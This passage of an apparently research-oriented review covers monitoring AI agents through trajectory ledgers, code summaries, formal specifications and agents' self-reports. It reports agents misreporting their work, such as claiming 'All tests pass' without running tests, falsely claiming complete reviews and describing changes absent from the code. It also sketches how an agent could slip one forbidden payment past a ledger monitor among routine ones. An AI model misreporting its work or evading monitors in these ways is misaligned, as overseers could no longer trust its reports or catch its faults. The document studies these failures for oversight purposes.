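A single check takes more tokens with a ledger because the writer has to read the whole trajectory and the reader then has to read the ledger. A second check more than makes up the difference, since it adds 2,100 tokens with the ledger and 30,100 without it. With eight rules, the ledger uses about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the trajectory for each rule. The ledger can never reduce token use by more than a factor of about 14, the ratio of 30,100 to 2,100.

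The calculation assumes that the rules arrive separately. If the company already has ten rules, it can check them all in one request, so the model reads the trajectory only once. In a test with simulated calendar tasks, this used about 51,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for a structured ledger, and was about as accurate. The ledger also saves less on short trajectories. On τ-bench, seven checks with the ledger used about half as many tokens as rereading, and on τ²-bench the ledger didn't reduce total token use until the third check. These figures count all tokens equally, although tokens a model generates usually cost more than tokens it reads.

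### Ten purchases in one line

The researchers checked whether the ledgers kept the recipient, amount or file involved in 611 successful actions on SHADE-Arena. The narrative ledgers recorded this detail together with the action in 71% of cases, and the structured ledgers did so in 30%. Most of the missing details were from repeated actions that the writer had reduced to a count. In one trajectory, the agent made ten purchases, and the structured ledger combined them into a single line without the amount needed to check a spending rule.

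Suppose a rule limits spending to $100, and two agents each book ten tickets, one at $9 each and the other at $11 each. Only the second agent breaks the rule, by spending $110. The ledger line "ten tickets booked" is accurate for both agents and shows what kind of work they did, but it doesn't preserve whether they stayed within the limit.

The structured ledger still scored .969 on SHADE-Arena's $100 spending rule. This is weak evidence that it preserves amounts, because 28 of the 31 trajectories with a payment tool broke the limit, so a reader could do well by flagging every payment. The paired purchase limits were a better test, because a one-cent difference changes the correct verdict. The narrative ledger reader got all five pairs right, and the structured ledger reader got three.

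One experiment used structured ledgers from specially trained writers. Removing the list of actions from the ledgers lowered the AUC from .901 to .685, while removing the task summary made no difference.

A plain request for a summary also produced worse results than the narrative ledger. The researchers asked the same writer for a concise factual account of what the user wanted and what the agent did, in at most 1,174 tokens. These summaries had an AUC of .743 on SHADE-Arena's single-action rules, against .882 for the narrative ledgers. Some of the gap may be due to length, since narrative ledgers averaged about 1,900 tokens. But the narrative ledgers still scored .818 under a 1,600-token limit that cut off 61 of 100 in the middle of an action.

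More training didn't reliably help. Writers trained on ledgers written by a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, named 73% of actions instead of 48%. But on τ-bench, which differed from their training material, their structured ledgers scored about .79 on single-action rules, compared with .925 for the untrained writer's.

### Fixed rules and text compression

The researchers also built a script that produces a short record, listing every tool call in order and copying out email addresses, amounts, account numbers, file paths and similar details. This record gave the highest AUC on τ-bench's single-action rules, both in their original form (.963) and in plain words (.932), and did the same on τ²-bench. It also used the fewest tokens, about 3,000 for seven checks on τ-bench, compared with almost 14,000 with a narrative ledger. The τ-bench comparison favoured the script, because it could read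 tool-call details that the text given to the writer omitted for half of the trajectories.

The script's record scored only .802 on SHADE-Arena, where the logs store the results of tool calls but not the instructions the agent gave to the tools. On τ-bench's combined rules, it scored .496, no better than guessing. The record leaves out the user's messages, but that can't fully explain that score, since one of those rules depends only on how many orders the agent changed.

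A company can also check rules without using a language model. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), ContrAgent tests tool calls against rules written in a formal vocabulary. It can block a proposed action or check a stored trajectory. On four benchmarks, it was competitive with model judges and took far less time per call. Someone has to write each rule in that vocabulary first, which is hard for a rule such as "don't share private information".

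Generic text compression did much worse. *LLMLingua-2* (2024) presents a tool, trained on examples from meeting transcripts, that shortens text by keeping only part of it. When Nagarajan and colleagues used it to shorten trajectories, the reader scored .513 on SHADE-Arena's single-action rules at the length of a ledger and .739 at four times that length. Neither the tool nor the ledger writer is given the reader's questions in advance, but only the ledger writer is told that recipients and amounts matter.

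*TRACE* (2026) instead compresses the trajectory into a latent state, a set of numbers inside a model. Using this state alongside the trajectory made the reader more accurate than several other kinds of monitor, but the reader still has to process the full text for every check. A person also can't inspect the numbers as they could a ledger.

### Where the evidence goes missing

Ledgers did worst when the evidence was in long files or messages. In 159 trajectories where agents worked with files and commands on a computer, the model scored .770 when it read the narrative ledger and .896 when it read the full trajectory. File contents and command outputs made up most of each trajectory, and the ledger writers often left out the relevant part.

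The researchers looked at 20 attacks that the 12B model caught in the full trajectory but missed with the structured ledger. In eight, the ledger lacked the evidence, such as a falsified salary or a command shortcut that copied documents to a hidden folder. In another six, the ledger contained the evidence but the model overlooked it. The remaining six were mixed, including one in which the ledger recorded a false figure as something the user had asked for.

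Adding the raw text of the agent's state-changing actions raised the structured ledger's score from .743 to .855, but the reader then had to process 14,900 tokens, almost as many as the 16,800 in the full trajectory. Using pointers in the ledger might reduce the token count, because a reader would open a long file only when a rule depends on its contents. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) proposes a system for agents' own working context that keeps some fields exactly, summarises or drops others, and replaces some with a pointer to the stored original. The system keeps the exact text when recovery of the original isn't guaranteed.

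Rules about the content of messages were also difficult to check. One prohibited sharing a person's private information with anyone else, and another prohibited transactions or data sharing that the user hadn't requested. Two Claude models labelled the trajectories, and a researcher settled their disagreements. The narrative ledger reader averaged .559 on the two rules, barely better than guessing, while the 12B model with the full trajectory averaged .685. With the ledger, the reader gave 36 of the 43 privacy violations the lowest suspicion score. A ledger may correctly record an email's recipient and subject but omit a home address in the body of the email.

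Some ledgers recorded an action but not who took it. In τ²-bench's telecom conversations, customers sometimes switched on roaming themselves, and a rule prohibited the agent from doing so. In 14 trajectories where the agent had complied, the narrative ledger recorded that roaming was switched on but not that the customer did it. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these trajectories, and all 14 when the rule was written in plain words. The 31B model made no such mistake when it read the full trajectories.

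Fabrication seems to have been rarer than omission. An automatic check searched the original trajectories for the names, amounts and other values in SHADE-Arena's narrative ledgers and found 82% of them. The researchers examined ten of the roughly 1,800 remaining values by hand and found that the check was wrong about all ten. Ten is a small sample, but most of the ledgers' known failures are omissions.

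Detecting several kinds of hidden sabotage was harder than checking one specific rule. On SHADE-Arena, the 12B model scored .560 with the structured ledger and .680 with the full trajectory, while the 31B model scored .751 with the full trajectory. If the writer leaves a fact out of the ledger, checking more rules against that ledger won't reveal it. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original trajectories and having a person review them before any decision with serious consequences.

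They didn't test agents that try to make the writer omit evidence. In a related experiment, they inserted sentences such as a claim that the user had approved the action in advance. None of the four they tried significantly changed how well the monitors detected sabotage. An agent that knew how ledgers work might not need to persuade the monitor. It could make one forbidden payment among nine routine ones, so that the writer records only that ten payments were made.

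## Tests on code: what descriptions and specifications disclose

Descriptions of code are easier to test than descriptions of an agent's past actions, because researchers can introduce a known fault by changing one line of a program and then check whether the description changes too.

### Planting a fault

In mutation testing, software engineers make small changes to a program to find out whether its tests would catch a bug. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) applied this technique to summaries in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They gave a model a program with the request "Explain the following code snippet in plain English". Then they made a small change that altered the program's behaviour and repeated the request in a fresh session. A person compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the person could tell what had changed.

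The researchers took 50 short Python programs written by people and made three faulty versions of each, 150 in total. One version had a statement mutation, which removes, repeats or moves a line. Another had a value mutation, which alters a constant or parameter. The third had a decision mutation, which alters an operator, for example by changing "less than" to "greater than".

| Kind of change | GPT-4 passed | GPT-5.2 passed |
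|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| All 150 | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.2 missed 22 faults, 12 of which were statement mutations. One possible reason is that a deleted line leaves no code to describe.

These programs were close to a best case, because most consisted of a single function. In a separate test on 12 programs that GPT-4 had largely written, GPT-4 passed the test for 76.5% of the mutations in single-function programs. The rate was 33.3% for programs built around one class (a bundle of data and functions), 28.4% for those with several classes, and 17.3% for those that also ran several threads at once. The position of the fault made no significant difference. Khatib and colleagues haven't repeated this test with GPT-5.2. They expect its accuracy to fall on complex programs too, though probably not as far as GPT-4's.

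### The usual algorithm instead of the actual code

Some of the failed summaries were too general. One program contained a function that follows a chain of links to its end and returns the item there. The researchers removed the returned value, which broke the rest of the program. GPT-4 hadn't mentioned the returned value in either summary, so both were accurate but neither revealed the fault.

Other summaries described the original program instead of the altered one. One function was meant to return the smallest element of a heap, a data structure that keeps that element first. When the researchers made the function return the last element, GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. In another program, a hash table was meant to grow when its size divided by its capacity passed a limit. The altered code multiplied the two numbers, but GPT-4 wrote that it divided them. It had apparently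 recognised a standard algorithm and filled in the standard details.

Labels in the code misled GPT-4 as well. One altered function printed the contents of customers' shopping carts after the word "Wallet:", and GPT-4 reported that it printed their wallet balances.

A judge who reads a summary like these learns the program's intended structure correctly. The summary is wrong only about the fault, which is what a safety review is meant to find.

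GPT-5.2 made better use of its knowledge of standard algorithms. In more than 48% of the cases it passed, it called the altered code a bug or wrote what the code should have been. A judge could learn of these faults, about 41% of all 150, from one summary. In the other cases it passed, a person found the change by comparing two summaries, but a company that receives a faulty program has no summary of the correct version. One of GPT-4's summaries accurately reported that a sorting function first checks whether a list has more than two elements. A reader would see nothing wrong unless they knew the check should be for more than one. The chance that a judge learns of a fault from GPT-5.2's summary alone is therefore between 41% and 85%, depending on what the judge already knows.

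A faulty heap also stands out because textbooks describe correct ones. They don't cover how a particular company should treat customers with no sign-up date, so a model summarising the deletion program might accurately report that blank dates become 1 January 1900 and present this as ordinary handling of missing data.

### A description translated from the code

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to produce most of the description, which keeps the model from filling in standard details. The system parses a Python program into a tree that shows its grammatical structure, then translates each part of the tree into a restricted form of English. A loop becomes "For each document in document_collection", followed by what happens to the document. Variable names, formulas and conditions usually pass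 into the English text unchanged, so a multiplication sign in the hash table's formula would still be there. The restricted English has its own formal grammar, which keeps its sentence structure unambiguous.

When code calls a software library, the rules fix the inputs and the place where the result goes, but a language model writes the short phrase that explains the action. The system also encourages the model that writes the code to summarise a complicated algorithm by its properties. For a sorting function, the user would read that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input, instead of having to follow each step.

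To find out how many bugs such a description would reveal, the researchers collected failures from two models on 148 programming tasks. Two experienced programmers examined each bug and its translated description. From the description, they could recognise 156 of the 191 bugs in DeepSeek V4 Flash's code and 169 of the 203 in Claude Opus 4.7's. Between 86% and 91% of these were clear from the faulty line and a few lines around it. A reader shown the right short passage could therefore have judged about 70% to 75% of all the bugs.

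Nearly half of the recognisable bugs came from requests that left something open. The model made a plausible assumption and, for example, filtered out records that the user wanted to keep, or returned a fallback value where the user expected an error message. The blank dates are one example of this type of bug. A test based only on the company's request might miss it, because the request doesn't mention blank dates, but someone at the company would know that undated records must stay.

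The other 35 and 34 bugs typically depended on details of Python and its libraries. A program might call the wrong library function or use one of the function's inputs incorrectly. The description can record the call correctly and still not help a reader who doesn't know the library. Suppose the deletion program reads dates with the setting "dayfirst = false", but the company writes the day before the month. The program would turn 3 April into 4 March, and a manager who read the setting in plain English probably wouldn't notice the error.

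### Why a describable fault goes undescribed

More than four fifths of the bugs in Yuan and colleagues' study would show in a faithful description, yet GPT-4's summaries revealed only half of the planted faults. The two studies used different programs and bugs, so the figures cannot be compared precisely. They are still compatible, because a model's own explanation can leave out faults that a careful description would reveal. The fault in the hash table, for example, is easy to put into words, but GPT-4's summary did not describe it.

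Translation by rule avoids this error, but it keeps nearly all the detail of the code, so a manager with a 5,000-line program would get a very long text in restricted English. That helps a judge who can't read code, but does little for one who has no time to read it.

The system therefore uses a language model to choose what the user should read. The model splits the request and the description into small pieces and links the pieces that concern the same behaviour. It then checks for linked pieces that disagree, requests that the code doesn't fulfil, and code that nothing in the request explains. When it finds any of these, it shows the user a question next to the relevant lines. For example, nothing in the company's request explains why a blank date should become 1900, so the model could show a question about whether the company wants this. If the model misses the line, the user may never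 read it, even though it is still in the description.

Removing these links lowered the share of correct programs on one set of tasks from 91.9% to 72.3% with GPT-5.4 and from 66.2% to 58.8% with DeepSeek.

The questions can also become a burden. On tasks based on finance papers, GPT-5.4 asked an average of 86 questions per program, and about 55% of them led to a change in the code. DeepSeek asked about 12 per program on the same tasks. On general programming tasks, the averages were about nine for GPT-5.4 and three for DeepSeek.

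Across both sets of tasks and both models, the share of correct programs started between 28.7% and 73.2% and rose to between 65.4% and 93.5%. In these tests, a language model played the user and could see a correct version of the program. A real judge often has to work out the intended behaviour without one.

Eight people also took part in a small study, four of them professional programmers and four with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that the model had failed on its first attempt, using the new system for some and three earlier methods for others. Participants rated the new system highest for finding problems and understanding the code. It slowed them down on short programs but compared better on long ones. Only 16 attempts used the new system, too few to tell how much the inexperienced participants benefited. The study didn't separately test whether the descriptions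 were faithful. The fixed rules make most of the text likely to be faithful, but the phrases a language model writes for library calls could still be wrong.

Some failures remained because the missing requirement appeared in neither the request nor the program, so comparing the two couldn't reveal it. In one task, the automatic tests expected the program to use a particular logging function that the request never mentioned.

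### Telling the writer to expect a fault

A simpler change is to warn the writer that the program is faulty. Twist and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, using eight models and 164 short Python functions, each with one planted bug. A model summarised the faulty function, then wrote a new version from the summary, without the old code.

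The models repaired an average of 38% of the functions after a neutral request for a summary, and 57% after a request that warned of at least one bug. They repaired 52% when they fixed the code directly, with no summary. One-sentence summaries led to the lowest repair rate, 34%.

Repair is an imperfect test of whether a summary discloses a fault. If the writer overlooks the bug and describes the usual algorithm, the new version may well be correct, but a judge reading the summary would learn nothing about the bug. The neutral summaries' poor results suggest that they also left out details the new version needed. Because every function contained a bug, the experiment doesn't show how often a warned writer would invent a fault in a correct program. A company that gave the same warning with every program would need to know that rate.

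The warning helped much less when models summarised their own failed solutions to another set of tasks. It led to repairs in 5.2% of cases, compared with 4.6% for direct repair. Twist and Zhang suggest that the summary often repeats the misunderstanding that caused the failure. The models had already failed these tasks and no longer had the task descriptions, so authorship isn't the only possible explanation for the low rates. Still, the result gives a company some reason to have a different model describe the code.

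### Missing facts in bug reports

Omissions also outnumbered fabrications when a model summarised bug reports. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 reports from Mozilla projects. Each summary had to cover the steps to reproduce the bug, the actual behaviour and the expected behaviour. Three reviewers found that about 47.9% of the summary segments were incomplete and 12.3% contained fabricated content.

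The instructions probably widened this gap, because they prohibited invented details, required "Not specified" where a report gave no information, and limited each summary to 90 or 180 tokens. A model with a longer limit and no warning against invention might omit less and invent more. But a company that asks for short, cautious summaries should expect many omissions.

### Specifications that a machine can check

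A specification states precisely what a program must do, so that a machine can check the program against it. A function's specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the result meets the postcondition for every permitted input.

If the proof succeeds, the specification covers everything the function can do with permitted inputs, much as the ranges in abstract interpretation cover every value. A judge can then read a few lines of specification instead of the code, without having to trust whoever wrote the code, but must still decide whether the specification requires enough.

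Sorting shows how easily they can require too little. Suppose a function receives a list x and returns a list y, and the postcondition requires only that y be in order:

$$\forall i < j:\; y_i \le y_j$$

An empty list meets this condition because it has no two elements that could be in the wrong order. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would therefore pass with a valid proof. The table shows what happens as the author adds requirements, using the input [3, 1, 3], whose correct result is [1, 3, 3].

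| What the specification requires of y | A wrong result that it accepts |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order, and as long as x | [0, 0, 0] |
| The same, and every value in y occurs in x | [1, 1, 1] |
| The same, and every value in x occurs in y | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, and every value occurs as often in y as in x | none |

The last version of the specification fully determines the result for a list of numbers. If the list contained customer records sorted by date, two records with the same date could still appear in either order. The specification also doesn't limit what else the function does, so a function that deleted the customer database and then returned the right list would satisfy it.

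Mistakes like these occur in real collections of specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications for testing whether models can write programs together with proofs. The researchers inspected a random sample of the specifications that a model had translated from one formal language to another, and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation, while others were incomplete when people first wrote them. The researchers also had a model compare each translation with its original, which caught attempts to replace a demanding postcondition with "true", a condition that every result meets.

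### What "verified" can leave out

Programs can pass verification at a high rate even when most of them don't specify what the result should be. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, using a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs from ten attempts at each of 164 standard programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved, for example, that they eventually stop, but no general claim that their results are correct.

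The prompt was largely responsible for the missing postconditions, since its own example had none, only sample inputs with the expected outputs. Dafny assumes those outputs during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way researchers report verification more than the method itself. On two harder sets of problems, about 90% of the accepted programs still lacked a postcondition.

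The researchers also tested their own system, which requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. The cause could be a weak specification, a faulty test, or an error in translating the program into its final language.

They illustrate the problem with a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition uses a condition reassuringly named "MaxCorrect", which requires only that the result not be negative. For the list [5, 3, 7], the function returns 0 and passes verification. A judge who relies on the name makes the same mistake GPT-4 made with the "Wallet:" label.

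Other studies found specifications that look relevant but require too little. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify that two numbers share no factor greater than 1, but it required only that they not both be even. The pair 3 and 6 meets that condition, although both are divisible by 3. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives an example of a weak check, that the length of a list is at least zero, which is true of every list.

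A specification can be too weak in one part and too strong in another. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that switches the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The model-written postcondition required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q". The precondition excluded inputs such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The verifier accepted this specification and another whose only postcondition was "true".

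Models can correctly state what a program should do. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that 92% of the preconditions and postconditions models produced preserved the intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. Failed verification wastes time, but the verifier reports it. A proof against the wrong specification is more dangerous to a judge because the verifier gives no warning that the specification is wrong.

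### Testing the specification itself

Mutation testing works for specifications too. An engineer can plant a fault in a correct program and check whether the verifier rejects the faulty program. If the verifier accepts it, the specification doesn't exclude that fault. For the letter-changing function, *Spec-Harness* reports completeness scores of 0.36 for the model's specification, 0.09 for the empty one and 0.94 for an exact one. The scores rank the specifications sensibly but don't identify what to repair. The empty specification can't exclude any fault, so its 0.09 reflects a technical limit of the verifier.

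Ordinary tests can also expose a bad specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared model-written specifications for 110 programs with experts' versions. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three postconditions, of which one was too weak, one was too strong and one was correct. The verifier accepted the program with all three, but tests revealed the two bad ones. In a few difficult cases, adding tests that were supposed to fail helped, such as a claim that a wrong result is correct. Someone still has to think of the right test, which for the deletion program is one with blank dates.

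For a safety property, the specification can be much shorter than a full account of the program. The company could require, for every record r,

$$\text{deleted}(r) \;\Rightarrow\; d(r) \text{ is not blank and } d(r) < \text{today} - 7 \text{ years}$$

where d(r) is the sign-up date in the original data, before the program changes anything. The faulty program would fail verification, because it deletes records whose original date is blank. If d(r) meant the date after the program had tidied the data, the faulty program would pass, just as it would pass an abstract interpretation that looked only at stored years. An AI system that derives the specification from its own code could easily choose the tidied date. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) warns that specifications extracted from code may inherit its bugs.

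A program that deletes nothing also satisfies this rule, because the rule is only a safety property. The company would need a second requirement to ensure that the program deletes old records, and a third to guarantee the backup.

### Reading a theorem without reading its proof

A theorem is to its proof as a specification is to a program. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results by its Astra model. According to Quartz (2026), the manuscript ran to 249 pages and came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A reader who trusts the checker can skip the proofs and read only the ten theorems and the definitions they use.

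An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of the missing step. Quartz reported that the ten proofs contained no such gaps, which it took to mean that every step was fully verified. The absence of gaps is good evidence that the steps were verified, but it doesn't show that the theorem in Lean is the one described in the manuscript. The reader also has to check whether the proof relies on extra axioms, because an author can assume a claim as an axiom without writing "sorry".

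Definitions can mislead even in a one-line theorem. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the checker accepts a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. The proof is correct for Lean's definition of subtraction, but a reader who assumes the ordinary definition would think the checker had accepted a false theorem.

People can also overstate a theorem when they describe it. Quartz wrote that Astra had generated solutions to ten long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims only that each result resolves a problem or makes substantial progress on it. A valid Lean proof is compatible with either description, so readers can tell whether a theorem solves the original problem only by comparing the two.

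On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI chose the results it considered significant enough from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Selection doesn't weaken a computer-checked proof, but a company that chooses among thousands of attempts may also pick unchecked arguments that are wrong but convincing.

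OpenAI made the first corrections within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, it withdrew three papers on 7 October because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI had warned that results without a Lean version might have problems.

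Lean would normally catch a sign error in an argument. It helps much less with a wrong statement or hypothesis, because it takes the statement as given and checks only whether the proof establishes it. If an author adds an assumption that makes a hard problem easy, Lean will accept a proof of the easier theorem. The press accounts don't identify which of the corrected papers had Lean proofs, so the corrections don't show how often a formally proved paper misstates its result. Techno-Science also notes that a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or answers an important question.

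OpenAI supplied shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups, so most readers have to rely on the papers. Some of these are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If such a paper has a Lean proof, a reader who only needs to know that the theorem is true can check the formal statement and its definitions instead of reading the argument. For the 58% of main results without a Lean version, somebody has to follow the argument to find out whether it works.

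## Field studies of the reports that AI agents write about their own work

Most software written by coding agents has no formal specification or proof. The developer gets a closing message in which the agent describes its work, and often uses it to decide what to check or accept. The agent's software also logs every tool call, so researchers can compare the message with what the agent did.

### One action in eleven

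Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) made this comparison in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The researchers treated the last message of each session as the agent's self-report. A language model split it into claims, and a mixture of fixed rules and model judgments matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

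$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions matched by a claim}}{\text{all actions in the log}}$$

The average over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so a self-report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions, or about one in eleven.

Much of this figure comes from the difference in length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Four claims can match at most four of the 59 actions, or 6.8%, even if one claim is "updated all 30 test files". In a long session, the last message may also cover only the developer's last request, while the log covers the whole session.

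The researchers also asked a model to read only the report and list the types of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that were listed. The average was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the action log. But a reader who listed four of 59 actions, all correctly, would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. The median score was 0.14, about what a reader would get by correctly listing one action per claim.

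Neither number measures how much of the omission matters to a judge. If the agent that wrote the deletion program opened 40 files to see how the company stores its data, the judge loses nothing when the report leaves that out. But the line that changes blank dates to 1900 may belong to a single edit, and a report could mention the other 58 actions and omit that one. A more useful measure would count only actions with serious consequences. In SWE-chat, 1,148 of the tool calls (0.3%) might qualify because they looked like commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't report how many of these the agents mentioned.

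### The same short report after good and bad sessions

The study's abstract says that neither figure depended on whether a session later needed human correction. The detailed results only partly support this. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers report no direct comparison for the reader's score. They found that the score didn't vary with how far an agent strayed from its plan, and that straying didn't predict later changes to the code. Together, these results don't show that the score was unrelated to later changes.

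Still, 1.6 points is about one action in a session of 59, far too little for a judge to notice. Agents seem to write much the same short report however the work went, so a judge can't tell from a report's length whether the work went well. Later changes to the code are also only a rough sign of trouble, because developers rewrite good code when they change their minds and keep bad code when they haven't noticed the fault.

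In 2,327 sessions the agent had stated a plan, and the researchers compared the order of action types in the plan, the log and the report. When an agent followed its plan exactly, its report usually resembled the log more than the plan. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). This measure is coarse because each report has only about four claims, and it doesn't show that the reports were false. But it suggests that a judge who uses a self-report to check a solution's structure may be reading about the structure the agent intended rather than the one it built, especially when the two differ.

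### Claims with nothing behind them

The model that matched claims to actions also judged whether the log supported each claim, but these judgments failed the study's check against a person's. The person reviewed 99 claims that the fixed rules couldn't settle and judged 36% of them supported, while the model judged 67% supported. Of the 63 claims the person rejected, the model had accepted 37. The model estimated that 35% of all claims were unsupported, and the researchers therefore conclude only that this estimate is probably too low.

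The rejected claims included "All tests pass", from an agent that had searched the test files without running any tests. The tests might have passed if the agent had run them, but a judge would still be wrong to treat the claim as a test result. Another agent wrote that it had created a pull request (a proposed change for a project's maintainers to review) when it had only looked at existing material.

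### Asked to read every file

Field data rarely show what an agent should have done, so a controlled test is a useful comparison. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task had a set of files that fit within every model's reading limit, and the prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set.

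A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of files it had opened.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
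|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 76.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the second and third rows misleading. Together these rows make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. At least 53% of the claims of a complete review were false (409 of 775, if every agent that read from all the files made that claim).

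Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that read from every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't, so unread lines explain most of the difference. The false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, partly because they admitted to gaps more often in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. But a judge who reads the admission knows that someone still has to look at the other files. Without an admission, a judge can't tell which of the first three rows a report belongs to, and across those rows the agents missed 45% of the defects.

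In 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required agents to hand parts of the review to other agents or prohibited it. Requiring delegation increased the share of complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, were still misleading. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

These percentages don't describe everyday use. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. A company could easily check this kind of claim. The researchers used each agent's tool calls to list the files it had opened, without relying on a model's judgment, and a company could attach such a list to every report.

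### Pull requests that don't match their descriptions

Maintainers of public software projects see agents' self-reports as descriptions of pull requests. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 of these by five agents. They scored how well each description matched the code:

$$s = 0.3\,s_{\text{scope}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{files}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{task}}$$

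The first term compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The second checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, changed, and the third checks whether its wording fits the type of task. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below that.

In a hand-labelled sample of 600 pull requests, the score caught only 55% of the serious mismatches, and 74% of those it flagged were real. If the same rates held for the whole collection, the true number of serious mismatches would be around 550, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the sample wasn't a simple random one. The score also can't detect a false statement about what the code does. The summary "Deletes records older than seven years" would probably score well for the faulty deletion program, because it fits the task and doesn't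 mention any unchanged files.

The researchers classified 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or unfinished text. These shares varied widely by agent. Claims of changes that weren't in the code accounted for 74.0% of the cases from GitHub Copilot, while leaving out significant changes was the main problem for Cursor and Devin.

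Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which submitted 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only eight of them accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Some of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for empty pull requests and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Mismatched pull requests were still more likely to be rejected after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but this doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections.

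Accepted pull requests with mismatches took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request. But the figures measure time until acceptance, not time spent reviewing, and the average for mismatched pull requests comes from only 115 of them. Pull requests with mismatches received fewer reviews and comments on average.

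### Claims that agents later withdrew

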